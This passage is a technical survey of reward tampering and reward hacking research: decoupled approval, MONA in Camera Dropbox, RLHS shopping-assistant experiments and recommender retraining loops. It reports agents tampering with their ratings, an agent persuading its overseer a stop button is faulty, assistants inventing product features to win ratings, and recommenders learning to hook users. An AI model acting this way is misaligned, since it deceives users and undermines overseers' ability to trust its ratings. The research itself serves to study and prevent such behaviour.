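where ∇log π(k|s) is the direction in which training must move the policy's parameters to make k more likely. The second part splits into two averages because the agent drew a and k independently. The average of ∇log π(k|s) is zero, since the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and raising some must lower others. The tampering term therefore vanishes, and on average the policy changes exactly as it would with honest ratings.

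The supervisor does not have to know that the button exists. Uesato and colleagues compare their method to one in which the agent describes each action to a person, who rates it before the agent carries it out, so the agent can't use the action to tamper with its rating. Decoupling has a similar effect without making the agent wait. In a simulated 3D world built to study tampering, the standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled agents did not and still did their task well.

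The proof assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. If the button instead adds 10 points only to ratings of button-pressing, those ratings average 10p, where p is the fraction of the time the agent presses the button, while ratings of working average 1. Once p exceeds 10 per cent, training makes the agent press more. A message that persuades the supervisor that one particular action is good would work the same way. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic kinds of tampering. Some assumption is unavoidable, because if tampering could replace every rating with the same number, no algorithm could learn from the ratings.

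They also assume that the supervisor knows the environment well enough to approve of the right actions, which the artificial supervisor in their experiments did by design. Decoupling protects the rating after she has given it, so it would not help in the earlier stop-button example, where an accurate forecaster approves of disabling the button because that leads to more points.

Farquhar and colleagues describe decoupled approval as similar in aim to MONA but dependent on stronger assumptions. They call the frozen-model roll-out "conceptually related" to decoupled approval. The two are alike in that decoupled approval separates the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor rates, while the roll-out separates the model that writes the summary from the model that decides. In the roll-out, however, the summary's reward still depends on the decision, so the agent could still benefit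 from a hint.

### A learned forecaster in Camera Dropbox

Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, began testing the list of methods in March 2026 with *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. His paper had not gone through peer review, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had published theirs in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. In Camera Dropbox, the agent is meant to push one box into a hole, but it can earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two.

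The hacking rates given earlier for this task, 91.5 per cent under ordinary training and 0.0 per cent under MONA with an exact forecast, come from data files that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the original runs but add no new ones. In those files, the agent given ordinary training did the task as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. Heath did rerun the version of the experiment that computes the best actions directly, without a neural network.

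He built his learned forecaster from two simple statistical models trained on moves sampled from recorded games. For a given move, one model estimates the probability that the agent will go on to behave as intended, and the other the probability that it will hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second. A push towards the hole with estimates of 0.6 and 0.1 would earn 0.5, and a push towards the camera with estimates of 0.3 and 0.4 would earn −0.1. In some runs he also calibrated the models, adjusting them so that, for example, events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

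His best run used one-step training, calibrated models and 512 sampled examples. The agent never hacked in that run, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. In every configuration with a learned forecaster, the usual problem was that the agent failed to do the task at all.

Heath's training runs were too short to show whether the learned forecaster prevents hacking. They lasted 768, 1,536 or 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original experiment. A game lasts at most 50 steps, so his best run, at 1,536 steps, covered about 30 full-length games, compared with about 20,000 for the original agents. The hack takes more moves than the intended behaviour, because the agent has to block the camera and then push in both boxes. An agent that seldom gets one box into the hole will hardly ever push in the second. Heath makes the same point, and adds that his forecaster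 may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, good or bad. He also ran most configurations only once. Training an ordinary agent for the same 1,536 steps would be a useful check. If it never hacked either, the absence of hacking in Heath's runs would not be evidence that the forecaster prevents it.

With a million steps, the agent might learn the intended behaviour, keep failing or start to hack. Hacking is a real possibility because a learned forecaster can repeat the same mistake. If its two models overrate the push that blocks the camera, they will do so every time the agent is in that position, and longer training will reinforce that push.

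Even if a long training run succeeded, a problem would remain for other tasks. One of Heath's models learns to recognise moves that lead to hacking, which is possible because anyone can count the boxes in a grid of sixteen squares. MONA is meant for cases where the overseer cannot recognise the hack, so she would have no examples of hacking to train such a model on. Heath suggests running longer training and testing the methods that play the task out, both with the overseer's policy and with the agent's own. Those tests would show whether safety declines along the list.

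### Learning to please the judge

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, objected in the comments under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues that MONA would teach an agent to please its judges but fail in the world. He imagined using MONA to train a general-purpose agent that operates a computer. The agent would take a trillion small actions, and for each one, three models would write 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) about whether it was a good idea, without seeing what it led to. One would argue for the action, one against it, and a third would judge. Kokotajlo also suggested that the problem might disappear above some level of ability, or that it might be solved by using copies of the agent with more time to think as judges, so that they improve as it does.

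Shah replied that an overseer can correct a weak agent's mistakes at the next step, and gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. Suppose an inattentive overseer approves of a click on "Menu". At the next step she sees the menu and approves of going back, and after that she approves of "Book". The agent sometimes clicks the wrong link but still books the table. Shah also thought that such an agent would need no debate, only a person or a single language model as overseer, and that each step could include perhaps a hundred small actions. Longer steps would reduce the amount of text the three models in Kokotajlo's version write, from a thousand times as much as the agent to ten times as much.

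Shah's reply works for mistakes that show up on the next screen. In the stop-button example, the agent told the forecaster that the button was faulty, and nothing on the next screen would have shown her otherwise. His answer therefore covers clumsy agents better than persuasive ones, which fits his premise that the agent is weak. The coding experiment gives him some support, because the MONA agent trained partly on a language model's ratings and still did better on reliable tests that it never saw in training. However, it was also rewarded for code that passed its own tests, so it was not learning from the ratings alone.

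Another commenter proposed a way to keep the judge useful as agents approach or slightly exceed human ability. A person sees a problem, its intended solution, the agent's reasoning so far and two possible next steps, and chooses the better step. Two debating models help by pointing out, for instance, that a step that looks impressive only rephrases something from 50,000 tokens earlier. A judge model learns to imitate the person's choices, the debaters learn to convince the judge, and the agent's approval comes from the judge's scores. The person is also meant to prefer steps she can follow, so that a correct leap she doesn't understand scores worse than many small steps to the same conclusion.

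That instruction makes the judge harder to fool with impressive nonsense, because nonsense is hard to follow too. It also excludes correct ideas that nobody can explain in small steps. The commenter thought the arrangement was fairly safe for agents that are below superhuman level and reason for less than a million tokens. He accepted that beyond this the judge might become so confused that her ratings had nothing to do with real success. He still preferred it to rewarding results, because he thought an agent could more easily fool a person about the outcome of a weeks-long task than about a single step.

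## Forecasts the agent can sway: the shopping assistant experiments

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue nearly the opposite, that people are easier to fool before they have seen how something turns out than afterwards. They studied chatbots that give shopping advice. Companies usually train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. People typically give this feedback straight after the conversation, but the value of advice depends on what the listener does with it and how that turns out, so the rating is partly a forecast. The chatbot has just told the listener what to expect, so it influences the forecast that its reward depends on.

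In one test conversation, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The shop offered three, at $1,021, $1,816 and $1,486, and she could see only the prices. None had 8K. An assistant trained on immediate feedback told her that the first and third did. She bought the first, pleased that it seemed to meet her requirement and saved her $465 over the third. An assistant trained with simulated outcomes told her that none of them qualified, and she bought nothing.

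Liang and colleagues call the first assistant's habit of inventing or exaggerating good points and leaving out bad ones "positive illusion". They see it as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people or systems aim at it. The assistant's answer affects the customer's beliefs, and her beliefs affect her rating, so the assistant has a control incentive on what she believes. The agent that persuaded its forecaster that a stop button was faulty also influenced its rating by changing its evaluator's beliefs. The researchers' project page, Princeton University's *RLHS*, lists emotions as another part of the evaluator's state of mind that an assistant can manipulate.

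### Whose beliefs set the reward

Suppose a conversation ends at step k, and the customer then acts for N more steps. The hindsight value of what follows is the discounted sum of the rewards she receives:

U = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), with t running from k to k+N.

Here sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is what she does, and θ stands for her preferences. At the end of the conversation nobody knows U, so it has to be estimated. Write z for the customer's state of mind, which includes her beliefs, and EU(s, z) for the average U if the world is in state s and she acts as someone in state of mind z would. Liang and colleagues then define two averages:

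- Foresight value = E[ EU(s, z) ], with s drawn from the belief of the customer, or of whoever is rating the assistant.
- Expected hindsight value = E[ EU(s, z) ], with s drawn from the belief of a world model, an AI model that predicts what will happen.

The formulas differ only in whether s comes from the customer's belief or the world model's. Suppose a television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The assistant falsely tells her that a set has 8K, and she buys it because she is now 90 per cent sure that it does. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The lie doesn't affect the world model's estimate, which is 5 per cent, so the expected hindsight value is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9. If the assistant tells the truth, she buys nothing and both values are 0. The assistant therefore gets a higher reward for lying under immediate feedback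 and for telling the truth under hindsight feedback.

The customer's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what she buys. Liang and colleagues accept this, but they require that her beliefs affect the predicted result only through her behaviour, never through the estimate of how a given purchase will turn out.

In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, Liang and colleagues defined hindsight value as the reward a person has received so far in the real environment, and assumed she can judge that reward accurately. The later definition replaces the real environment with the world model. This fits the training method better, since in both versions the method simulates outcomes instead of waiting for them.

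### What the theorem covers

The theoretical result concerns how far ahead the evaluator can see. Suppose every reward lies between a minimum and a maximum, and the evaluator sees the first N steps of what follows. The difference in value that she finds between two assistants is then within

γᴺ⁺¹ · (maximum reward − minimum reward) / (1 − γ)

of the true difference over an unlimited future. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the possible error is 18 when N = 0, which is how Liang and colleagues treat ordinary immediate feedback. At N = 50 it is about 0.09.

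Theorem 1 extends this to comparisons of two histories that start from the same information. It assumes a "Boltzmann-rational" evaluator, who prefers the better history with a probability that rises with the gap between them. With a typical setting, she would choose the better history 88 per cent of the time for a gap of 2, and choose either one with equal probability if there were no gap. A designer can bring her choices as close as desired to those of an evaluator who sees the whole future by showing her enough of it.

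The proof shows only that, with discounting, the rewards the evaluator does not see add up to a small amount. It assumes that what she does see is correct, so it does not cover a world model that makes mistakes. For that case, Liang and colleagues argue separately that a designer can remove the assistant's incentive to manipulate the model's errors by keeping the conversation out of the model's prompt. The model may still be wrong, but its errors will not depend on what the assistant wrote.

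Their framework also limits the assistant to giving advice, and the customer starts to act after the conversation ends. In the January version, Liang and colleagues also state that they assume her preferences stay constant and the assistant's output does not change how the world responds to her actions.

### Training the assistants

Liang and colleagues built three advice settings, covering products, restaurants and online courses. Each has ten categories, such as televisions, Italian restaurants or data science courses. Each option has a price and eight features. A feature's description can be favourable, unfavourable or missing, so each category has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible feature profiles. In the shopping task the customer chooses among three options. She never sees the features, and in some scenarios she doesn't see the prices either, so she has to ask. Some customers also want the cheapest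 option that meets their requirement.

The assistants were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two shops, decided at each whether to buy one of the three options or nothing, and then chose the shop whose service it preferred. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons for each assistant, set 1,000 aside for validation and generated another 1,200 scenarios for testing.

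They varied what the simulated customer knew when it compared the shops:

- With immediate feedback, it knew only the conversations.
- With partial hindsight, it also learned a limited amount about the outcome, such as whether the product it had bought met its requirement.
- With full hindsight, which they call oracle hindsight, it had all the information about the outcome.

They then trained the assistants with two common methods. In PPO, the assistant writes new answers, and a reward model trained on the comparisons scores them. In DPO (direct preference optimization), the assistant trains directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Both methods are one-step training because they evaluate each answer as a whole.

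The researchers measured how well the customer did with a "true utility". It is 0 if she buys nothing, −1 if the product lacks the feature she needs, and 1 if it has the feature and price doesn't matter to her. If it has the feature and price does matter, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by what she paid. For example, a customer who pays $950 when a $770 product would have done gets 0.81. The simulated customer also rated her satisfaction from 1 to 5, which they rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

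The results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task were:

| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| **PPO, immediate feedback** | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| **PPO, partial hindsight** | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| **DPO, immediate feedback** | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| **DPO, partial hindsight** | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell. The trained assistant had a near-perfect satisfaction rating but a utility of −0.71, well below the 0 a shop would score by turning every customer away. If every customer had bought something and none had cared about price, that score would mean that about 85 per cent of them bought the wrong product.

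Partial hindsight raised utility slightly above zero. The best possible score is below 1, because in some scenarios no product is suitable and the right advice is to buy nothing. With full hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together. Llama-3-8B showed the same contrast between immediate feedback and partial hindsight. In the final version of the paper, published in July 2026, Liang and colleagues report that hindsight simulation also improved on RLHF in the restaurant and course settings.

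Liang and colleagues also tested how good the world model needs to be. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the outcomes for the results above. When they used the assistant's own, much smaller model instead, the simulations were less accurate, but utility after PPO training was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger model and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

Because a model simulated the customer throughout training, the researchers compared its judgments with people's. They had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios from the training set. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its buying decisions matched people's 95 per cent of the time.

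### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States to try the trained assistants. Each person got one of ten scenarios, a requirement such as 8K resolution, and an assistant trained with either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, received answers that the assistant had written in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

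| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5)** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Rating afterwards (1 to 5)** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **True utility** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret rate, from decisions to return the product** | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were almost identical, so people could not tell the better assistant from the worse one when RLHF normally asks them. A person's first rating was not significantly linked to how well the purchase turned out with the assistant trained on immediate feedback, but it was with the other assistant. The assistant trained on immediate feedback gave false information in 80 per cent of the scenarios, and the other did so in none.

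This is the best evidence in the paper that immediate ratings are poor forecasts, because people gave the second rating after they had learned the facts. But they were shopping for something the researchers had told them to want, and they weren't spending their own money. They also saw the assistants' behaviour in only ten scenarios, so the figures for false information are less reliable than you might expect from 200 participants. People who bought nothing learned nothing new before rating again, so an assistant that wrongly talked someone out of a suitable product would not have received a lower second rating for it.

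### Truthfulness outside the shop

Training on these narrow tasks also changed how the models answered unrelated questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, the model trained with partial hindsight chose the true answer more often than the untrained model, while the model trained with immediate feedback chose it less often.

HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a given text contains made-up claims. Guessing would be right about half the time. Llama-3-8B's accuracy was:

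| | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| **Immediate feedback** | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| **Partial hindsight** | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The gains over the untrained model are small, from 0.01 to 0.04, and most of the gap between the two methods comes from immediate feedback making the model worse. In another test, from the TrustLLM benchmark, models judge whether a particular use of personal information is acceptable, such as a search website collecting social security numbers to rank its results. The score is a correlation, and higher is better. The untrained model scored 0.615, the model trained with immediate feedback 0.603 and the one trained with partial hindsight 0.664. Learning to mislead shoppers apparently made the models a little less truthful in general, although these effects were measured on small models and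 a few benchmarks.

### Hindsight that is still a forecast

Despite its name, hindsight simulation uses a forecast-based reward, because the evaluator reacts to a model's prediction of the outcome and no one waits to see what actually happens. Immediate feedback also relies on a forecast, but the customer makes it just after listening to the assistant, whereas the world model in hindsight simulation has not heard the assistant. The results are therefore evidence for preventing the agent from influencing the forecaster, and much weaker evidence for waiting to observe real outcomes.

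This protection is incomplete. The assistant's messages do not affect the world model's errors, but the assistant can still steer customers towards products whose value the world model overestimates. Suppose the world model gives one brand of television an 80 per cent chance of having 8K when the true chance is 10 per cent, and correctly gives another brand 50 per cent. Buying the first brand has a simulated value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and a true value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The second brand is worth 0 by both measures. Training would teach the assistant to recommend the first brand.

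The problem is harder when the agent makes something instead of describing something that already exists. A television's resolution is the same whatever the assistant says about it, so the world model doesn't need the conversation to make its forecast. If an agent writes a contract or a program, a forecaster has to read it to predict how it will work out, and a misleading comment in the program can distort the forecast. Similarly, the neighbour in the pear tree example can't forecast the harvest without looking at how the gardener planted the tree. Leaving the conversation out of the forecast therefore depends largely on the assumption that the assistant only advises, which does not hold for agents that act on a computer.

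After the simulated purchase, the customer rates the service based on both the outcome and what the assistant told her. An assistant might persuade her that she really needed 4K, and she would then be satisfied with a 4K television even in hindsight. The theory excludes this by holding preferences constant, and the experiments exclude it by giving the simulated customer an "absolute requirement". Real shoppers change their minds, sometimes for good reasons, and a rating given afterwards doesn't distinguish those changes from ones caused by sales talk.

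Liang and colleagues report another kind of failure. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, and the description of a third, at $584, did not mention racks. The assistant trained with partial hindsight told her that only the $950 model qualified. She bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so she had no cause for complaint in the simulated outcome. She never learned about the $770 model. Because partial hindsight covers only what the customer chose, Liang and colleagues note that it may still encourage an assistant to hide prices or mislead people about them. Full hindsight would reveal the cheaper model, but outside an experiment, people seldom learn about everything they did not buy.

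### The dispute with the MONA researchers

Farquhar and colleagues discuss this work in their MONA paper and disagree with its conclusion. They classify flattery and similar misleading answers as single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not prevent. But they think feedback on outcomes, even simulated ones, encourages multi-step hacking, and they cite their frozen-model roll-out, in which nationality again influenced the loan decisions. They would keep foresight feedback and address single-step hacks through scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they could not check unaided. They expect this to be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities.

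Liang and colleagues attribute the problem to relying on evaluators' foresight. As long as an evaluator has to predict outcomes, the system gains by making her predictions too optimistic, and their experiments show how overoptimistic those predictions can become. They expect their method to improve as AI does, because a more capable world model gives evaluators more accurate outcomes to react to. They think the world model has to be capable for this, but doesn't have to be aligned with human values.

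Farquhar and colleagues regard an accurate simulator as less of an advantage, because it brings back the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning. Both groups can be right, because they worry about different errors. In the shop, the measure of the outcome was sound, because a customer who needs 8K is better off with a television that has it. The customer's forecast was wrong, so replacing it with a better one helped. In the loan task, the measure itself was flawed, because the labels rewarded decisions that used nationality. Predicting a flawed measure more accurately teaches the agent to exploit the flaw more reliably.

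The two set-ups are otherwise much alike. In each, the agent writes a text, another model that is not being trained makes a decision after reading it, and the score for that decision feeds into the reward for the text. This arrangement produced honest advice in one case and hidden discrimination in the other.

An assistant with more duties could face both problems. Suppose it sells the television and also handles returns, and its reward depends on whether the customer still has the set after a month. It gains by giving her the wrong deadline for returning it. A simulation of the month that included the assistant's later messages would also reward this. An evaluator who judged the sale on the day would not reward the wrong deadline, but the assistant could still win the evaluator over with a false claim about 8K.

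| | Liang and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Length of task** | One piece of advice, after which the customer acts | Two steps with a language model, up to 50 moves in a grid |
| **What was wrong with the reward** | The customer's forecast | The measure of the outcome |
| **Who judged in advance** | A customer who could not see the products' features | A model that could read the agent's work, or a computed forecast |
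| **Test with human participants** | 200 people, ten shopping scenarios | None |

The shopping experiments also represent foresight in a way that favours hindsight. The customer has to judge the assistant's claims without the product descriptions, and the simulated outcome then supplies the missing fact. But that fact, the television's resolution, did not depend on anything that happened later, so an overseer with the product description could have caught the lie without a simulation. MONA assumes an overseer of roughly this kind, with time, help and access to information. Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem from cases where evaluators merely lack information during a conversation, because in theirs the harm comes through what the user does next. This difference matters to the user, but a missing fact about the present and a mistaken forecast can have the same effect on the evaluator's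 rating.

One could help settle the dispute by training a third shopping assistant on immediate ratings from an evaluator who can see the product descriptions. If it did as well as the assistants trained with simulated outcomes, better-informed foresight would be enough for tasks like this one. If it did worse, experiencing an outcome would matter too, beyond the facts it reveals. The return-desk example would test the other side's claim, because it gives the assistant a later step in which it could improve a measured outcome. Neither group has run these experiments.

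## Recommenders that choose by predicted long-term engagement

A video site or news app serves the same user day after day, whereas the shopping assistant advised each customer only once. The site's or app's engineers can therefore record what a user does after each recommendation. They can use these records to train a forecaster, a model that predicts how much she will use the service in future if it shows her a particular item now. The recommender then shows her the item with the highest prediction.

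In symbols, Q̂(s, a) is the predicted long-term metric, such as watch time over the rest of the session, when the service shows item a to a user in state s. The state includes whatever the service knows about her, such as her viewing history. The recommender's policy is

π(s) = argmax Q̂(s, a), over the available items a.

This looks as short-sighted as one-step training, because engineers fit Q̂ by ordinary prediction from past recommendations and what users did next. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that such a system can still end up with the same policy as full reinforcement learning if its operators keep deploying it and retraining the predictor on the results. Their example of a short-sighted system with a long-term metric is YouTube's 2016 recommender, which ranked videos by expected session watch time.

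### A two-state example

Suppose a service can show each user either news or bait, and each user is either neutral or hooked. A neutral user gives 2 points of engagement for news and stays neutral, or 1 point for bait and becomes hooked. A hooked user gives 4 points for bait and stays hooked, or 0 for news and returns to neutral. The predictor estimates a user's total engagement over this visit and the next two.

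The first logs come from a policy that shows everyone news, except for a little bait shown at random. This random bait, called exploration, provides the only records of how people respond to bait. Showing news to a neutral user earns 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 points over three visits. Showing her bait first earns 1 point and makes her hooked. The old policy then shows her news, which earns 0 and returns her to neutral, and the third visit earns 2, for a total of 3. For a hooked user, starting with bait earns 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 and starting with news earns 0 + 2 + 2 = 4.

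So in round one the recommender keeps showing news to neutral users and starts showing bait to hooked ones. Hardly anyone is hooked, but the change also affects neutral users who see bait by chance, because the service now shows them bait on their next two visits as well. When the engineers refit the predictor to the new logs, bait for a neutral user earns 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, against 6 for news. In round two the recommender therefore shows bait to everyone.

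| Predictor fitted to the results of | Neutral user, news | Neutral user, bait | Hooked user, news | Hooked user, bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The original policy (round one)** | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| **The round-one policy (round two)** | 6 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| **The round-two policy (round three)** | 7 | 9 | 5 | 12 |

Round three changes no choices. No sequence of three items earns more than 9 points from a user who starts neutral, so the loop has found what full-horizon training over three visits would have found. The system now hooks users to collect points from them later, although the recommender only picked the highest number in a row of the table and the predictor only estimated what users would do.

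The long-term optimization comes from repeatedly refitting the predictor to outcomes caused by the last policy. The prediction for showing bait to a neutral user tripled between rounds one and two because the service had begun to exploit hooked users, which made hooking more users worthwhile. A metric covering two visits would have been enough to make the recommender show neutral users bait, since bait would then beat news by 5 points to 4 in round two. If the metric covered only the current visit, the recommender would show neutral users news in every round, but it would still show bait to anyone who got hooked during exploration.

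### Why the loop amounts to reinforcement learning

Carroll and colleagues argue that the loop carries out policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first step, policy evaluation, estimates how much reward each action leads to if the current policy makes all the later choices, and the loop does this when the predictor is fitted to the latest logs. Policy improvement then switches to the action with the highest estimate, which happens when a recommender that picks the highest prediction is deployed.

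Each round works like learning from an expert's forecast rewards, with the previous version of the recommender as the expert. The improved recommender then becomes the expert for the next round, so the new forecasts are based on better future recommendations, and the recommender improves again. With finitely many policies, the improvement must eventually stop, which happens only when the policy satisfies the Bellman equation. The final policy is therefore the best one over the whole horizon.

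The argument needs several assumptions:

- The engineers refit the predictor to the results of the policy that is currently running.
- Its errors are small enough, including for items the service rarely shows. Without exploration, the predictor in the example would have had no records of bait.
- Users respond to the same items in the same way from one round to the next.
- The user sees what the predictor ranks highest, with no later stage that filters or reorders the items.

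The textbook proof also assumes a metric that either adds up rewards to a fixed end, such as the end of a session, or discounts them indefinitely. It does not strictly cover a window that slides forward with every visit, as in the example, although the loop still found the best policy there.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that long-term values are hard to estimate and that users' behaviour probably changes over time. They call their algorithm an oversimplification of real systems and say nobody has yet studied how much these differences reduce a recommender's ability to influence people. When the algorithm's assumptions roughly hold, they suggest treating the longest horizon in a recommender's metrics as its effective horizon. A system trained on session watch time would then plan, in effect, to the end of the session.

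Carroll and colleagues had heard that some engineers knew of this, but believed that nobody had published the argument explicitly. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), which describes work on YouTube, had come close. It notes that repeatedly training models on long-term value and pushing them to the server can be viewed as generalized policy iteration. However, that project set out to do reinforcement learning, while Carroll and colleagues were writing about systems whose builders may think of them as short-sighted.

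### How closely platforms follow the loop

A later YouTube system is close to the algorithm in Carroll and colleagues' appendix. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model that YouTube first used to rank videos on its watch page and later on its home and Shorts pages. The model learns continuously from what users did over the past few days, uses what it learns to rank videos, and occasionally promotes a random video to the top. Each version trains on about 1 per cent of traffic, which it ranks itself, so it learns from the results of its own choices.

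The model ranks each video by

p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave)) × lift.

The two probabilities are that the user clicks on the video when she reaches it in the list and that she abandons the list there. Lift is how much more future reward YouTube expects if she clicks than if she leaves. Suppose one video has a click probability of 0.2, a leaving probability of 0.1 and a lift of 6, and another has 0.1, 0.1 and 10. Their scores are 4 and 5, so the second ranks higher even though users are half as likely to click on it. In live tests, the first version raised a measure of long-term user satisfaction by 0.21 per cent over the previous system, and a better model of clicking added another 0.66 per cent.

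YouTube departs from the assumptions in some ways. Other models choose the shortlist of videos, and a further stage reorders the ranking, for example to add variety. The model balances several objectives, mainly satisfaction with what people watched rather than raw clicks. It also assumes that future reward depends only on which video the user clicks. Training on recent data helps it keep up with changing tastes, but a few days of records don't cover a recommendation's effects a month later. Training could therefore reinforce influence that raises reward within days, but probably not a slow change in someone's interests.

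Other companies have stopped after one round. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a single update based on the long-term value of the existing policy. According to the paper, repeating the update would in theory reach the optimum, but the team was satisfied with the substantial improvement from one. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also makes one improvement step, because business constraints required the new policy to stay close to the old one. In the two-state example, one round leaves neutral users with news. But a company that ran the same project again a year later, on logs from the improved system, would be doing a second round.

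Some field evidence suggests that retraining can carry the effects of one policy into the next. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a temporary campaign that showed users more of one category of content. Their feeds stayed different after it ended because the recommender had learned from their responses. The paper's explanation is that the system had underestimated how much some users liked the category and rarely showed it to them, so it had little chance to learn otherwise. If this is right, the campaign revealed an existing preference. A campaign that created the preference could produce the same pattern in the logs, so the result supports the claim that retraining carries effects forward but doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed.

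### What recent systems measured

Several companies have since trained on predictions of long-term outcomes, or on signals chosen because they predict such outcomes. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest looked for early signs that a user would come back. The researchers studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent of them were then active on three or more days in each of the next two weeks. The best predictors of this change were saving images and exploring chains of related images, which the researchers call a "rabbit hole". Skimming many topics seemed to be a good sign at first, but it was a bad sign after the researchers adjusted for how much each person had seen.

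Pinterest then rewarded its ranking models for the saves, downloads and screenshots that followed a recommendation in the same session. By Carroll and colleagues' rule, refitting these models would extend their effective horizon only to the end of the session, not to the weeks over which the researchers measured return. Engagement and retention improved in live tests, and Pinterest adopted the method for its home feed, search, related images and notifications. Wang and colleagues say their evidence linking deeper activity to faster return is observational, so part of the link may come from users who were already becoming more interested.

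*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a similar approach in audio recommendation. Its "stickiness" model forecasts how strong a listening habit a user will form with an item, which the paper contrasts with the common practice of predicting brief engagement. Repeated live tests showed higher engagement with the app. Because the target is the habit, the forecast does not measure whether the user will be glad to have formed it.

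Developers of language-model assistants have begun to use the same methods. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) applied them to Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. They trained a model on records of real users to make 39 predictions about what will follow a given reply, such as whether the user will gain an insight, complain, leave, or return within some number of days. The system scores several candidate replies by a weighted sum of these predictions and picks the highest-scoring one. Since this was too slow for live conversation, they trained the chatbot to produce the kinds of reply that score well.

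Before testing this on real users, Zhu and colleagues tried different weightings on simulated ones. Scoring replies only by whether the user would return raised predicted retention by 0.78 percentage points, about half the 1.54 points gained with a mix of 26 predictions, because replies hardly differ in their predicted effect on whether a user returns much later. Scoring them only by whether the user would agree with the chatbot raised predicted retention by 1.47 points, nearly as much as the mix. But users then wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress, which the researchers attribute to people disclosing less rather than feeling better. Rewarding long messages had the opposite effect and led users to dwell on their troubles.

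In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the new chatbot raised the share of users who returned after one day by 2.15 points and after seven days by 2.60. Users also agreed with the chatbot more, appreciated it more and reported more insights. The researchers did not measure whether symptoms improved, because too few people complete the standard depression questionnaire and dropout biases the results. They also did not measure lasting changes in what users wanted or believed. The study describes one deployment, so it resembles round one of the loop. Round two would begin if Slingshot AI refitted the predictor to conversations with the new chatbot.

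Meta had earlier used a quicker signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained an assistant on the predicted chance that a user would mark a reply with a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant 8 to 14 days later. The most strongly trained version received 28 per cent more hearts. It also said "bye" in 2.8 per cent of replies, up from 0.72 per cent, because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. Han and colleagues suggest retention as a future target, but warn that long-term signals are much harder to model. Training on retention would probably discourage needless goodbyes, but also reward the assistant more for keeping people dependent on it.

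None of these papers reports a test of whether its system changed users' preferences. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, criticizes companies more broadly for rarely measuring longer-term outcomes and for training mainly on preferences expressed within a single session. Measuring engagement and retention cannot substitute for testing whether preferences changed. In the two-state example, an ordinary live trial of the round-two recommender would show engagement over three visits rising from 6 points to 9, which looks like a success. To detect the hooking, the service could give both groups the same items after the trial. Users from the control group would give 2 points for news, and users from the other group would give 0.

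### Breaking the loop, and the price

The simplest way to break the loop is never to refit the predictor to the new policy's results. If the engineers in the example retrained only on the original logs, the predictor would keep giving bait 3 points and news 6 for a neutral user, however often they did so. But those logs would go out of date. Wang and colleagues warn that fixed stand-ins for long-term value can stop matching what users do as interests change, and they present regularly updating their own signals as an advantage.

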